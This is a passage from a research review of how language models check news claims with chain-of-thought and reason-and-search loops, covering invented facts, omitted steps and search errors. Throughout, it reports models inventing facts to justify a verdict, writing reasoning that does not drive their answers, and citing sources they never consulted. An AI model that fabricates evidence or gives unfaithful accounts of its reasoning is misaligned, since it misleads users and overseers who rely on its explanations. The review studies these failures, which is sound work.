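Even a gap within a single question does not show whether the invented fact or the verdict came first. A model might lean towards a verdict and then make up a fact to support it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested both directions on AVeriTeC claims, with the evidence included in the prompt. It used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that can fill in the words of an answer in any order, so Devasier could fix the verdict and have the model write a justification around it.

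When the fixed verdict was wrong, the model defended it in 56% of cases, and in 13% it did so by inventing facts. One claim correctly dated Amy Coney Barrett's Supreme Court confirmation to October 26, 2020. The model wrote that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates. When Devasier gave these justifications back to the model and had it choose a verdict, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86% or more when it worked normally and 97.1% when it had justifications written by people.

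Text-davinci-003 writes from left to right, so a verdict written after CoT reasoning can't have influenced that reasoning. But the model could already have been more likely to give one verdict than another before it wrote the verdict.

#### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it.

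*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' fact-checking verdicts follow from their own intermediate answers. It used 178 AVeriTeC claims that come with yes-or-no questions whose answers determine the verdict. A model answered the questions and gave a verdict, then the researchers changed some of the answers and had it give a verdict again. Across eleven models, the original verdict matched the model's own answers 72% of the time on average. The verdict matched the answers both before and after the change only 49% of the time. A twelfth model, the largest, did much worse, at 45% and 10%.

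The models' verdicts often did not follow from the answers they were supposedly based on. The models could often reach the right verdict without those answers, since their average accuracy was 82% when they skipped the questions. Ignoring a changed answer can also be reasonable, because the change may contradict other information the model has. The mismatch almost disappeared when a program computed the verdict from the answers. But in that setup the model only has to copy its answers into the program, so the result does not show how the model reaches a verdict by itself.

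On other tasks the written steps matter more. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model chains of made-up facts linking invented names. Replacing a name in the written reasoning changed the final answer to the one the new name implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and instead replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had a different result, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases. Editing the text therefore somewhat exaggerates how much the model relies on a step, perhaps because the model rereads the altered text and follows it.

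The difference between these two studies probably comes from whether the model has another way to reach the answer. Training can't have taught it anything about made-up names, so it has to use the steps. For a news claim, it may have learned many relevant facts, or may at least lean strongly toward a verdict based on how the claim sounds. An invented fact should therefore reduce accuracy most when the model has little other information to use.

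A model can also settle on an answer well before it finishes writing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. These estimates agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text at only 61.9% of steps. Replacing the text of many later steps barely changed accuracy. The method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it cannot detect when a model settles on a wrong one. None of the study's seven benchmarks involves checking news claims.

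Much of this research leaves out wrong answers. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), it is standard practice to test only examples that the model originally answered correctly. Such tests can show that a model relies on its reasoning when it answers correctly, but Zhang and Gao's 40 examples are all cases in which something went wrong. A wrong verdict can also follow correct reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a case in which the model reasoned correctly that a claim was refuted and then entered "supported" as its verdict.

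Omitted steps are harder to test than invented facts because there is nothing in the trace to remove. The obvious test would be to insert the missing check, with its correct result, and see whether the verdict improves. Somov and colleagues came close when they corrected wrong intermediate answers. Across their four datasets, models generally followed changes from right to wrong more reliably than changes from wrong to right, although the difference was smaller on AVeriTeC. HiSS also adds checks, but it changes when the model searches as well, and Zhang and Gao report only F1 scores for their experiments with parts of HiSS removed.

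Invented facts probably cause some wrong verdicts, given how far false justifications pulled LLaDA's verdicts down. Omitted steps probably do too, as the war claim suggests, but this has much less experimental support. Neither 43% nor 60% is a good estimate of the share of CoT's errors that these failures caused.

### Newer models

No later study appears to have counted both failures in the traces of newer models checking news claims. The 2023 figures are for text-davinci-003, and how often current models fail in these ways is unknown.

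The closest thing to an update comes from Park and colleagues, who also looked for errors in unedited reasoning. They collected explanations of 200 moral scenarios from six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. Omissions were the most common type for every model. Park and colleagues report them in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning chains, but give GPT-5.2 an overall error rate of 23%, so the larger figures are probably shares of the flawed chains. Models newer than text-davinci-003 therefore still leave out steps, but the study doesn't show how often they do so on news claims, because what counts as a necessary step in a moral judgement is quite different.

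Repeating the count today would also require different rules, because reasoning models write much longer traces and often correct themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined erroneous steps that the final answer did not use. In 40% of the cases checked by hand, the model had abandoned that line of reasoning and tried another, and in 33% it had corrected the mistake. An annotator who marked every false statement would count these as hallucinations despite the later correction or change of approach. Long traces are also repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the others. The CoT traces that Zhang and Gao print are only one to three sentences long, so one bad sentence could affect the answer more.

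Later fact-checking papers mostly repeat the F1 scores. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) quotes HiSS's 53.9 and 37.5 and reports a 25% relative improvement over HiSS. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) lists a system called L-Defense at 0.61 on RAWFC and HiSS at 0.53, but on the later version of LIAR it lists L-Defense at only 0.30 and HiSS at 0.37. These comparisons may mix two ways of averaging F1, and they don't show whether the newer systems invent fewer facts or check more of the claim.

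## How reasoning without search produces invented facts

Zhang and Gao assume, following earlier research, that a model most likely invents facts because it lacks knowledge of the claim's context. This explains why the model has no true fact to give, but not why it gives a false one instead of writing that it does not know. That depends on how a model produces a one-pass trace and on the examples it has to imitate.

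### How an invented fact gets into the trace

Each of the four CoT demonstrations for LIAR contains a claim, two or three sentences of specific findings, and then a label. None includes a statement that information is missing. When the model is given a new claim, the most probable continuation is more findings of the same kind, whether or not the model has learned any. Standard prompting avoids this problem because the model writes only a label.

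The most probable sentence about an event is usually accurate if the training data contained many accurate accounts of it. When there were few, the most probable sentence may only be typical of the subject. Politicians often express their views in speeches, so "gave speeches proclaiming his love for war" is a likely phrase in text about a politician who supposedly loves war. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token even when its probability is low, and readers can't tell from the text whether it was low.

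Each sentence also affects the next. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split CoT into two stages. With $Q$ for the question or claim, $R$ for the reasoning and $A$ for the answer,

$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R).$$

The model first writes the reasoning, then chooses an answer that depends on both the question and the reasoning. The first stage is itself a chain. If the reasoning consists of the tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, then

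$$P(R\mid Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(r_t\mid Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

The model generates each token from all the tokens before it and cannot delete any of them. The war trace begins "During his term as the 45th President of the US". The rest of the sentence then had to describe something Trump did as president, so the real remark, from the 2015 campaign, no longer fit. The model may at first have got only the period wrong, and this mistake may have led to the invented speeches.

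The model can also take the missing detail from the claim. In the spending trace, it wrote a total of $4.1 trillion and then "Of that," which needs a share after it. The four printed demonstrations contain no percentages, so the only ones in its context were the claim's 57 and 1. The model copied both, which fitted the sentence and the subject.

Newer models also build on false statements in a prompt. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, questions about internet standards with three false statements planted in each. In some traces, the model flagged a planted error but still generated further invented facts that agreed with the question.

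### What the demonstrations teach

The reasoning in the demonstrations contains findings that a checker could get only from particular sources.

| Claim in the demonstration | Finding in the reasoning | Where a checker would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Crayola's top crayon molder was colorblind | He said he had only blue-green colorblindness | An interview with him |
| Bernie Sanders said 85 million Americans have no health insurance | He cited the survey accurately in an op-ed but left out context on CNN | The op-ed, the broadcast and the survey |
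| Navy lawyers charged Nancy Pelosi with treason | A Navy spokesperson "told PolitiFact" that this isn't true | PolitiFact's reporting |
| Cheri Beasley backs tax hikes on families making under $75,000 | Expert analyses put any effect at around $350 | The analyses, which the reasoning does not name |

The prompt includes none of these sources. The Pelosi example is the clearest case, because the spokesperson was answering PolitiFact. To write something similar about a new claim, a model without search has to recall a published fact-check or make up a finding that sounds like one. The demonstrations therefore probably teach the model to cite evidence it does not have.

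This is an inference from the prompts, and Zhang and Gao did not test it. They could have replaced the findings with widely known facts, or added a demonstration that admits to a gap, and then counted the invented facts again. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the validity of the reasoning made little difference to CoT's accuracy, while its relevance and the order of its steps mattered more. That result is consistent with models copying the form of a demonstration whether or not its content is supported.

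The demonstrations can't be the only cause, though. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, used CoT prompts without solved examples. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, one model wrote "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave a wrong answer, although it had no access to either site. Models evidently pick up this way of writing in training too, and the demonstrations may only strengthen it.

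It is also unclear how much of Zhang and Gao's error counts the table explains, because those counts come from RAWFC and the paper prints only the demonstrations for LIAR. The war trace appears beside another demonstration, about the arrested professor, but its reasoning also names no source for the grounds it gives for his arrest.

### Why a bare verdict can score higher

In 2023 CoT scored a few points below standard prompting on both datasets. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but writing out the reasoning could also lower scores in at least two ways.

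One is that the model has to commit to a single account. A model may have some sense that a claim is doubtful without being able to recall a specific reason. With standard prompting, it can use that impression directly. With CoT, the verdict depends on whatever reasoning the model happens to write. Suppose the model finds three accounts of an event plausible. One has a probability of 40% and makes the claim true, while the other two have 30% each and make it false. Overall the model leans 60 to 40 towards "false", but if it writes out only the most probable account, it will answer "true". Averaging over all possible traces would preserve the overall leaning:

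$$P(A\mid Q)=\sum_R P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R).$$

Greedy decoding produces only one of those traces. (It chooses one token at a time, so that trace may not be the most probable one.) Zhang and Gao's results do not show whether this happened with text-davinci-003.

The other possibility is that the model already favours a verdict and writes reasoning to support it. The reasoning then adds little except more chances for error. On the spending claim, the model answered "true" both with and without reasoning.

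Wan and colleagues tested this idea on three small open models by comparing each model's direct answers to multiple-choice questions with its answers after CoT. One of their datasets, StrategyQA, has questions that depend on unstated facts, and they also ran a version that supplied those facts.

| Questions (accuracy in %, direct → CoT) | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.1 → 69.0 | 70.5 → 74.2 | 62.3 → 76.6 |
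| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.4 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 66.6 → 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 → 62.9 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 73.4 → 80.8 | 76.0 → 81.7 | 71.2 → 73.8 |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 21.7 → 34.3 | 29.1 → 48.0 | 24.4 → 52.8 |

CoT lowered accuracy only for Mistral on two of the datasets, so these results don't show that reasoning generally hurts. The StrategyQA results are more relevant to news claims. Supplying the facts raised the accuracy of direct answers by 12 to 14 points, while reasoning without the facts raised it by about 3. Reasoning helped two of the three models more when they had the facts. The models mostly lacked information, and they could not make up for that by writing more.

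Wan and colleagues used the spread of a model's probability over the answer options to measure how strongly it favoured one before reasoning. When Mistral strongly favoured one option on CommonsenseQA, its reasoning was shorter, covered the alternatives less and more often supported the original choice. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be reasonable, since a model often favours one answer strongly because the question is easy, and easy questions need less explanation.

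A second experiment, by Wan and colleagues, is better evidence. They gave one model another model's reasoning on questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one the first model gave directly. They kept only reasoning that contained enough information to settle the question. The first model followed it in 38–51% of cases when its own preference was strong, compared with 57–83% when its preference was weak. Ignoring the reasoning was sometimes right, because the other model could be wrong. Still, if a strong preference can override a complete argument for another answer, it can probably also shape the model's own argument. When such a model has no true reason for the verdict it prefers, it may well make one up, as LLaDA sometimes did in Devasier's experiment.

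### When reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning can also bring out facts that a model knows but does not give when it answers directly. Gekhman and colleagues compared three models with reasoning on and off, using the same two sets of questions and again no search. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, so there was little to work out. Reasoning still improved the results for every model on both sets. When a model answered each question many times, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions it got right at least once in some cases.

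They found two reasons for this. The first is that each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer, even if the text is meaningless. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace, and had the model answer again. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler, compared with 27.9% for ordinary reasoning. On the other set, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, compared with 56.9% for ordinary reasoning. The filler therefore produced most of the improvement on a single attempt, although very long filler made the results worse again on SimpleQA-Verified.

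The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each reasoning trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. These lists helped more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it went through the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king. When given filler instead, it named the seventh king.

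The model has to supply those facts from memory, and it can get them wrong. The list helped because the model had named the earlier kings correctly. If it had made up some of them, it would have continued from a false list. In the same study, traces with false facts led to fewer right answers.

This may explain why written reasoning can help current models although it did not help text-davinci-003. Gekhman and colleagues report that early studies found filler text did not improve answers, and suggest that training models to reason may have changed this. Text-davinci-003's short traces also left little room to recall related facts, so it probably gained little from either the extra text or the recall.

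### Whether the model corrects itself

A longer trace gives a model the chance to notice its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues examined how often DeepSeek-R1 did so, using questions about the documents that define internet standards, which made each statement easy to check. One group of questions contained no errors and asked for details such as a document's publication date. Another group consisted of "why" questions with the three planted errors. They collected five answers to each question and kept those on which the model failed consistently, usually in at least four of the five.

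| Average per trace | Accurate questions the model got wrong | Questions with planted errors the model failed to correct fully |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | None | About 3 |
| Planted errors the model accepted | None | 26% |
| False statements of the model's own | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Its own false statements that it kept | 46% | 56% |
| Its own false statements that it corrected or rejected | 54% | 44% |

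The model corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the errors planted in the questions, but fewer than half of the false statements that it added itself in the same traces. Lu and colleagues selected only questions that the model failed, so these figures describe only failures. Successful traces might contain more corrections.

The traces with wrong answers to accurate questions also contained about twice as many moments of reconsideration as a comparison group with right answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that reconsidering a false statement often strengthens it. The comparison is weak because the wrong answers mostly concerned details such as dates, while the comparison group consisted of "why" questions. Questions about dates may simply lead to more reconsideration.

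Their editing experiment is more convincing. They changed the reasoning in failed traces at different points and had the model continue. It accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the false outcome. Early edits had more effect than late ones. Sometimes the model accepted a correction and dropped one false statement but kept others that led to the same kind of error. Correcting one invented fact is often not enough once the model has written several that agree with each other.

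### Why invented facts are hard to detect

A program can try to detect an invented answer without looking anything up. It can check how probable the model's tokens were, ask the model how certain it is, or have the model answer repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Cheng and colleagues tested whether CoT makes these methods less reliable, using 768 combinations of three kinds of CoT prompt, four datasets, four models, eight detection methods and two ways of marking answers.

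The study measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. CoT lowered the AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. This is only modest evidence of a general effect, because AUROC would fall in about half of them by chance even if CoT had no effect, and many combinations share the same models and questions.

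Their multiple-choice tests show a clearer change. On a set of science questions, CoT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7%, but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 86.0% to 77.4%. This may be partly because CoT mainly corrects low-confidence answers, leaving the high-confidence errors. That would be a good result overall, but a reader who relied on the model's confidence would be less likely to notice the remaining errors.

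In the Matthau example, the model's stated certainty in its wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0 with CoT. Repeated sampling was more useful because it produced the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, in one of 20 answers with one method and three of 15 with another, and this disagreement gave some warning that the usual answer might be wrong. Methods based on agreement between answers generally remained more reliable under CoT. Zhang and Gao produced one trace per claim, so they could not have used this warning.

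### How often current models invent facts without search

AI companies measure invention without search by asking models "closed-book" factual questions, which the model has to answer from memory. The results depend heavily on whether the model is willing to abstain. Suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly. If a test counts only right answers, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a guess has an expected score of

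$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

so the model should answer only when $p$ is above one half. LIAR and RAWFC, which have no label for abstention, are tests of the first kind.

Newer models do not always abstain more than older ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often on closed-book questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error.

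Knowing more facts and admitting ignorance are different abilities. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, an independent test, but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, was much more cautious on a multilingual test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, it answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared. Abstaining kept its overall error rate low, but if the remaining answers were right, it attempted about 45% of the questions and still got roughly 27% of those wrong.

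The same summary includes a test of questions with false premises, which are somewhat closer to false news claims. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. But rejecting a false premise is only part of checking a claim, and a model can reject one for an invented reason.

The clearest figures on guessing by OpenAI's models are from 2025. *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, from The Day After AI, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave invented answers to about 26% of SimpleQA questions, against about 75% for the older o4-mini. Much of this drop may come from the newer model abstaining more often, but the two rates do not separate abstentions from correct answers. The questions were also chosen to be difficult. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the factual claims made by the larger gpt-5-thinking were incorrect.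 The gap between 26% and 4.5% does not measure the benefit of searching, because the questions, the model and the unit counted also differ.

Published scores may also show a model at its best. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

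None of these rates can replace the 43% that Zhang and Gao found in CoT's errors, because these rates measure final answers to factual questions. Zhang and Gao counted invented statements in the reasoning behind wrong verdicts. A model could write several false facts in its reasoning and then abstain from a final answer.

Better recall also cannot help a model verify claims about events that happened after its training knowledge ends. Anthropic gives that date as June 2026 for Mythos 5.1. Without search, the model can only abstain on claims about later events or guess from what it knows about earlier ones.

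## How a reason-and-search loop changes the errors

A model that can search does not have to rely on memory, so it should invent fewer facts. With ReAct, it chooses its own queries and can follow up on what it finds. But it can also choose bad queries, misread the results or stop too soon.

### The ReAct algorithm

At each step the model has a context, which consists of everything it has read and written so far. Yao and colleagues write this as

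$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, such as a search result, and each $a$ is an action. The model picks its next action with a probability $\pi(a_t\mid c_t)$ that depends on the whole context.

A simple search agent can choose only from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that do something outside the model, such as running a search. ReAct enlarges this set to

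$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so writing a thought also counts as an action. A thought has no effect outside the model and returns no observation. It only extends the context to $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat{a}_t)$, where it can influence the next action.

When checking a news claim, the model might write a thought that it needs Trump's exact words about nuclear weapons, and its next action might be to search for them. The loop ends when the model gives a verdict or reaches a step limit.

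Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for using Wikipedia. "Search" takes a name and returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page. "Lookup" takes a word or phrase and returns the next sentence on the page that contains it, like the find function in a browser. "Finish" ends the task with an answer. They kept the search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about where to look.

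The prompt contained three handwritten traces for FEVER and six for HotpotQA. The limit was five steps for FEVER and seven for HotpotQA, because more steps did not improve the results. Only 1.33% of the FEVER traces with correct answers used all five steps.

ReAct lets the model search for evidence but doesn't require it to check every part of a claim. The model can finish at any step, even if it has found no evidence.

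### Results on FEVER and HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B in 2022. For the majority vote, the model wrote 21 chain-of-thought (CoT) traces and a program took the most common answer.

| Method | FEVER, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 57.1 | 28.7 |
| CoT | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| CoT with majority vote | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Searching without thoughts | 58.9 | 25.7 |
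| ReAct | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct gives no answer in time | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| The vote, then ReAct if fewer than half the traces agree | 64.6 | 34.2 |

CoT scored slightly below standard prompting on FEVER, as it later did on news claims. ReAct beat CoT on FEVER by 4.6 points, but beat the majority vote, which uses no search, by only half a point. The combinations did best on both datasets, which suggests that searching and repeated recall correct partly different mistakes. Systems trained specifically for these tasks were far ahead at the time, scoring 89.5 on FEVER and 67.5 on HotpotQA.

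Yao and colleagues compared the methods' errors by labelling about 200 HotpotQA traces by hand, roughly 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers for each method.

| Type of trace | CoT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 14% | 6% |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% |
| Empty or useless search results | – | 23% |
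| Answer right in substance but different from the label | 28% | 29% |

(The figures for ReAct's wrong answers cannot come from exactly 50 traces, since 47% would be 23.5 of them, so that sample was probably a slightly different size.)

The drop from 56% to zero is far too large to be chance, but the difference among right answers, seven traces against three, could be due to chance.

On HotpotQA, ReAct replaced invented facts with more reasoning errors and useless searches. CoT got 70.6% of questions wrong, with invented facts on about 40% of all questions and reasoning errors on another 11%. ReAct got 72.6% wrong, with reasoning errors on about 34% of all questions and useless searches on another 17%. For each method, these two kinds of error add up to about 51% of all questions. ReAct's traces were more factual, but the model did not answer more questions correctly.

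These figures are for question answering, not claim checking. A HotpotQA question has a short answer in Wikipedia, and the wording of the question specifies what to find. A news claim may be partly true, and the model has to identify which facts matter before it can search for them.

### Why ReAct still invented facts about news claims

Zhang and Gao found fact hallucinations in 28% of ReAct's errors on RAWFC, compared with none in the HotpotQA sample. Both samples are small, but zero out of 50 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 7%. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

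The two teams labelled errors differently. The categories for wrong answers in Yao and colleagues' HotpotQA table add up to about 100%, so each trace apparently received a single label. If a search found nothing and the model then made up a fact, an annotator could have put the trace under useless search results. Zhang and Gao had no category for failed searches, and they could mark a hallucination in any trace that contained one. Some of the traces in their 28% may therefore be ones that Yao and colleagues would have put in another category.

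The search results also differed. On HotpotQA, the model could read the opening of a Wikipedia page and then look up further sentences. Zhang and Gao's program filtered fact-checks out of the Google results and gave the model only the top remaining snippet. Snippets often end mid-sentence, and the best source on a fact-checked claim is often the fact-check, so the model was more likely to be missing a fact when it wrote its next thought.

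The studies also used different language models, and neither labelled both models' traces on the same task, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. The labels and the search results seem enough to explain most of the gap between their results. Whatever the cause, the zero on HotpotQA is a poor guide to how ReAct behaves on news.

### Search agents on political claims

*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) describes a larger test of ReAct on political claims. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 with each rating, with and without Google. The models could search up to three times and received previews of ten pages each time, with PolitiFact's pages removed. The table counts a verdict as correct if it falls in the same half of the scale as PolitiFact's rating, with half-true and above counted as true.

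| PolitiFact rating | GPT-3.5, no search | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, no search | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 49.1% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Mostly true | 42.4% | 67.3% | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Half true | 36.2% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Mostly false | 79.6% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| False | 81.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Pants on fire | 92.2% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.9% |

(The models could also answer "uncertain", and it is unclear how the accuracy figures treat those answers.)

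Searching raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy across the six ratings from 63.5% to 73.3%, and GPT-4's from 75.2% to 78.2%. Most of the improvement was on claims in the true half of the scale. Both models got worse at mostly false claims, GPT-4 by 13 points. Such claims contain some truth, and a search may find the true part more easily than the facts that undercut the claim.

One printed trace shows this. Trump said the Obama administration had paid Iran $400 million in ransom. The agent searched twice, confirmed the payment, and found that people disputed whether it was a ransom. It answered "half-true". PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False after consulting experts, who said the payment did not amount to a ransom.

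When only the exact PolitiFact rating counts as correct, search did not improve GPT-4's average accuracy, which was 36.7% without search and 34.4% with it. With search, GPT-4 labelled under 4% of the half-true claims correctly. The additional evidence evidently did not help it distinguish between PolitiFact's ratings.

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, used a similar loop with two models. The main model writes queries, and a second model, which has web access but is not given the original claim, runs them and returns a summary. They tested the loop on 588 claims from LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims, with the ratings reduced to true and false. They also tested two of the models on FEVER-v2, a trickier successor to FEVER.

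| Main model (F1 in %) | LIAR-New, no search | LIAR-New, search | FEVER-v2, no search | FEVER-v2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58.4 | 57.5 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.9 | 58.6 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 (0125 version) | 58.9 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 | 71.3 | – | – |

On LIAR-New, GPT-4 is the only model in the table whose 95% intervals with and without search do not overlap. Its gain from search is surprising because its training data, which ran to December 2023, covered the period of the claims, while GPT-3.5's ended before any of them appeared. If search only filled gaps in memory, GPT-3.5 should have gained more. Tian and colleagues suspect that stronger models reason better and can't recall everything in their training data. They also noticed that an older version of GPT-4 wrote more concise queries, which returned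 more relevant results.

Some of the gain came from reading PolitiFact's own verdicts, since its site was the most used source. With a search tool that could block the site, GPT-4's score fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above its score without search. GPT-3.5's score did not change.

Search made no difference to GPT-4's performance on FEVER-v2 and worsened GPT-3.5's. The claims in FEVER-v2 come from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in both models' training data. Search adds little when a model can already answer correctly without it, and it can introduce misleading information.

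Later results are also mixed. Removing web search from the multi-tool agent in *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025) lowered its F1 score on LIAR by only 1.8 points. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a loop that could request a second search got 47.6% of 63 AVeriTeC claims right, compared with 38.1% for a single search, but it did slightly worse than the single search on 55 climate claims. The same model reached 87.3% on the AVeriTeC claims when given the evidence human annotators had found, so most of its errors there came from failing to find that evidence.

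### Poor searches and misread results

A useless search result does more damage in a loop than in a single search, because the model plans its next step around it. Yao and colleagues observed that such results derailed the model's reasoning and left it struggling to recover. In the federal-spending trace, one irrelevant snippet led the model to stop searching and give a verdict.

Where the model searches matters a great deal. When Tian and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia search, GPT-3.5 scored about 50 on LIAR-New, roughly ten points lower than with the web and also lower than with no search. Wikipedia has little information about recent remarks by state politicians, and the model apparently treated the results as relevant anyway. The number of results may matter too. GPT-4 scored 66.9 with ten results per query, 64.7 with five and 63.7 with two, although the intervals overlap.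 Zhang and Gao used a single snippet, which is at the low end of this range.

Search helped most when a claim lacked some written evidence, such as a document it referred to. When a claim left out the place or the speaker, some models did much worse with search than without. Tian and colleagues think their searches returned information about the wrong place. Without search, a model tends to treat a claim as being about the United States, which is usually right for PolitiFact.

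For some claims, a search returns nothing useful. Zhang and Gao give the example of someone who says they saw a rare weather event in a small town, when no news site covered the event. The right response would be to abstain, which neither LIAR nor RAWFC allows.

A model can also find relevant pages but draw the wrong conclusion. In 2014, Representative Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer American companies. PolitiFact rated this True because both had parent companies overseas. Quelle and Bovet's agent ran one search, for Miller's "current ownership and headquarters", and found that Miller was an American brewery in Milwaukee. It answered that both were still American companies, "although their ownership has changed", and labelled the claim false.

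The agent found the change of ownership, which was the fact that mattered, but dismissed it. It also searched for the current owner when it needed the owner in 2014, and it never searched for Anheuser-Busch. The agent got its information from real pages, so none of these errors is a fact hallucination in the usual sense. A reader would probably trust its verdict, which cited four sources, more than an unsourced one.

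### Repeated queries

Yao and colleagues describe one error specific to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating the same thoughts and actions. They counted these loops as reasoning errors and suspected that greedy decoding caused them. This is plausible, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it keeps repeating text for as long as repetition is the most probable continuation.

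An agent can repeat a search in different words. Quelle and Bovet print a trace about Trump's statement on April 20, 2016, that Ted Cruz was "mathematically out of winning" the Republican nomination. The agent used all three of its searches on slightly different requests for the delegate count and got the same New York Times page each time. It then reasoned that Trump had not yet reached the 1,237 delegates he needed, so Cruz was technically still in the race.

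That does not follow, because Cruz could lose any chance of a majority before another candidate had won one. PolitiFact found that Cruz needed at least 678 more delegates and only 674 remained to be won, although he might still win over some uncommitted delegates. The agent never searched for either number. Its verdict of "mostly-true" still matched PolitiFact's, so an accuracy test would count this trace as a success.

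Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, found that models repeated queries even when prompted to look for new information. They tried two remedies with GPT-4o-mini on 631 short claims: ending the search when consecutive queries or results were nearly the same, and adding an extra prompt for more varied queries.

| Method | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
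| No remedy | 0.87 | 0.67 | $0.44 |
| Stop after two similar queries or results | 0.87 | 0.68 | $0.29 |
| The same, with a prompt for variety | 0.86 | 0.65 | $0.29 |

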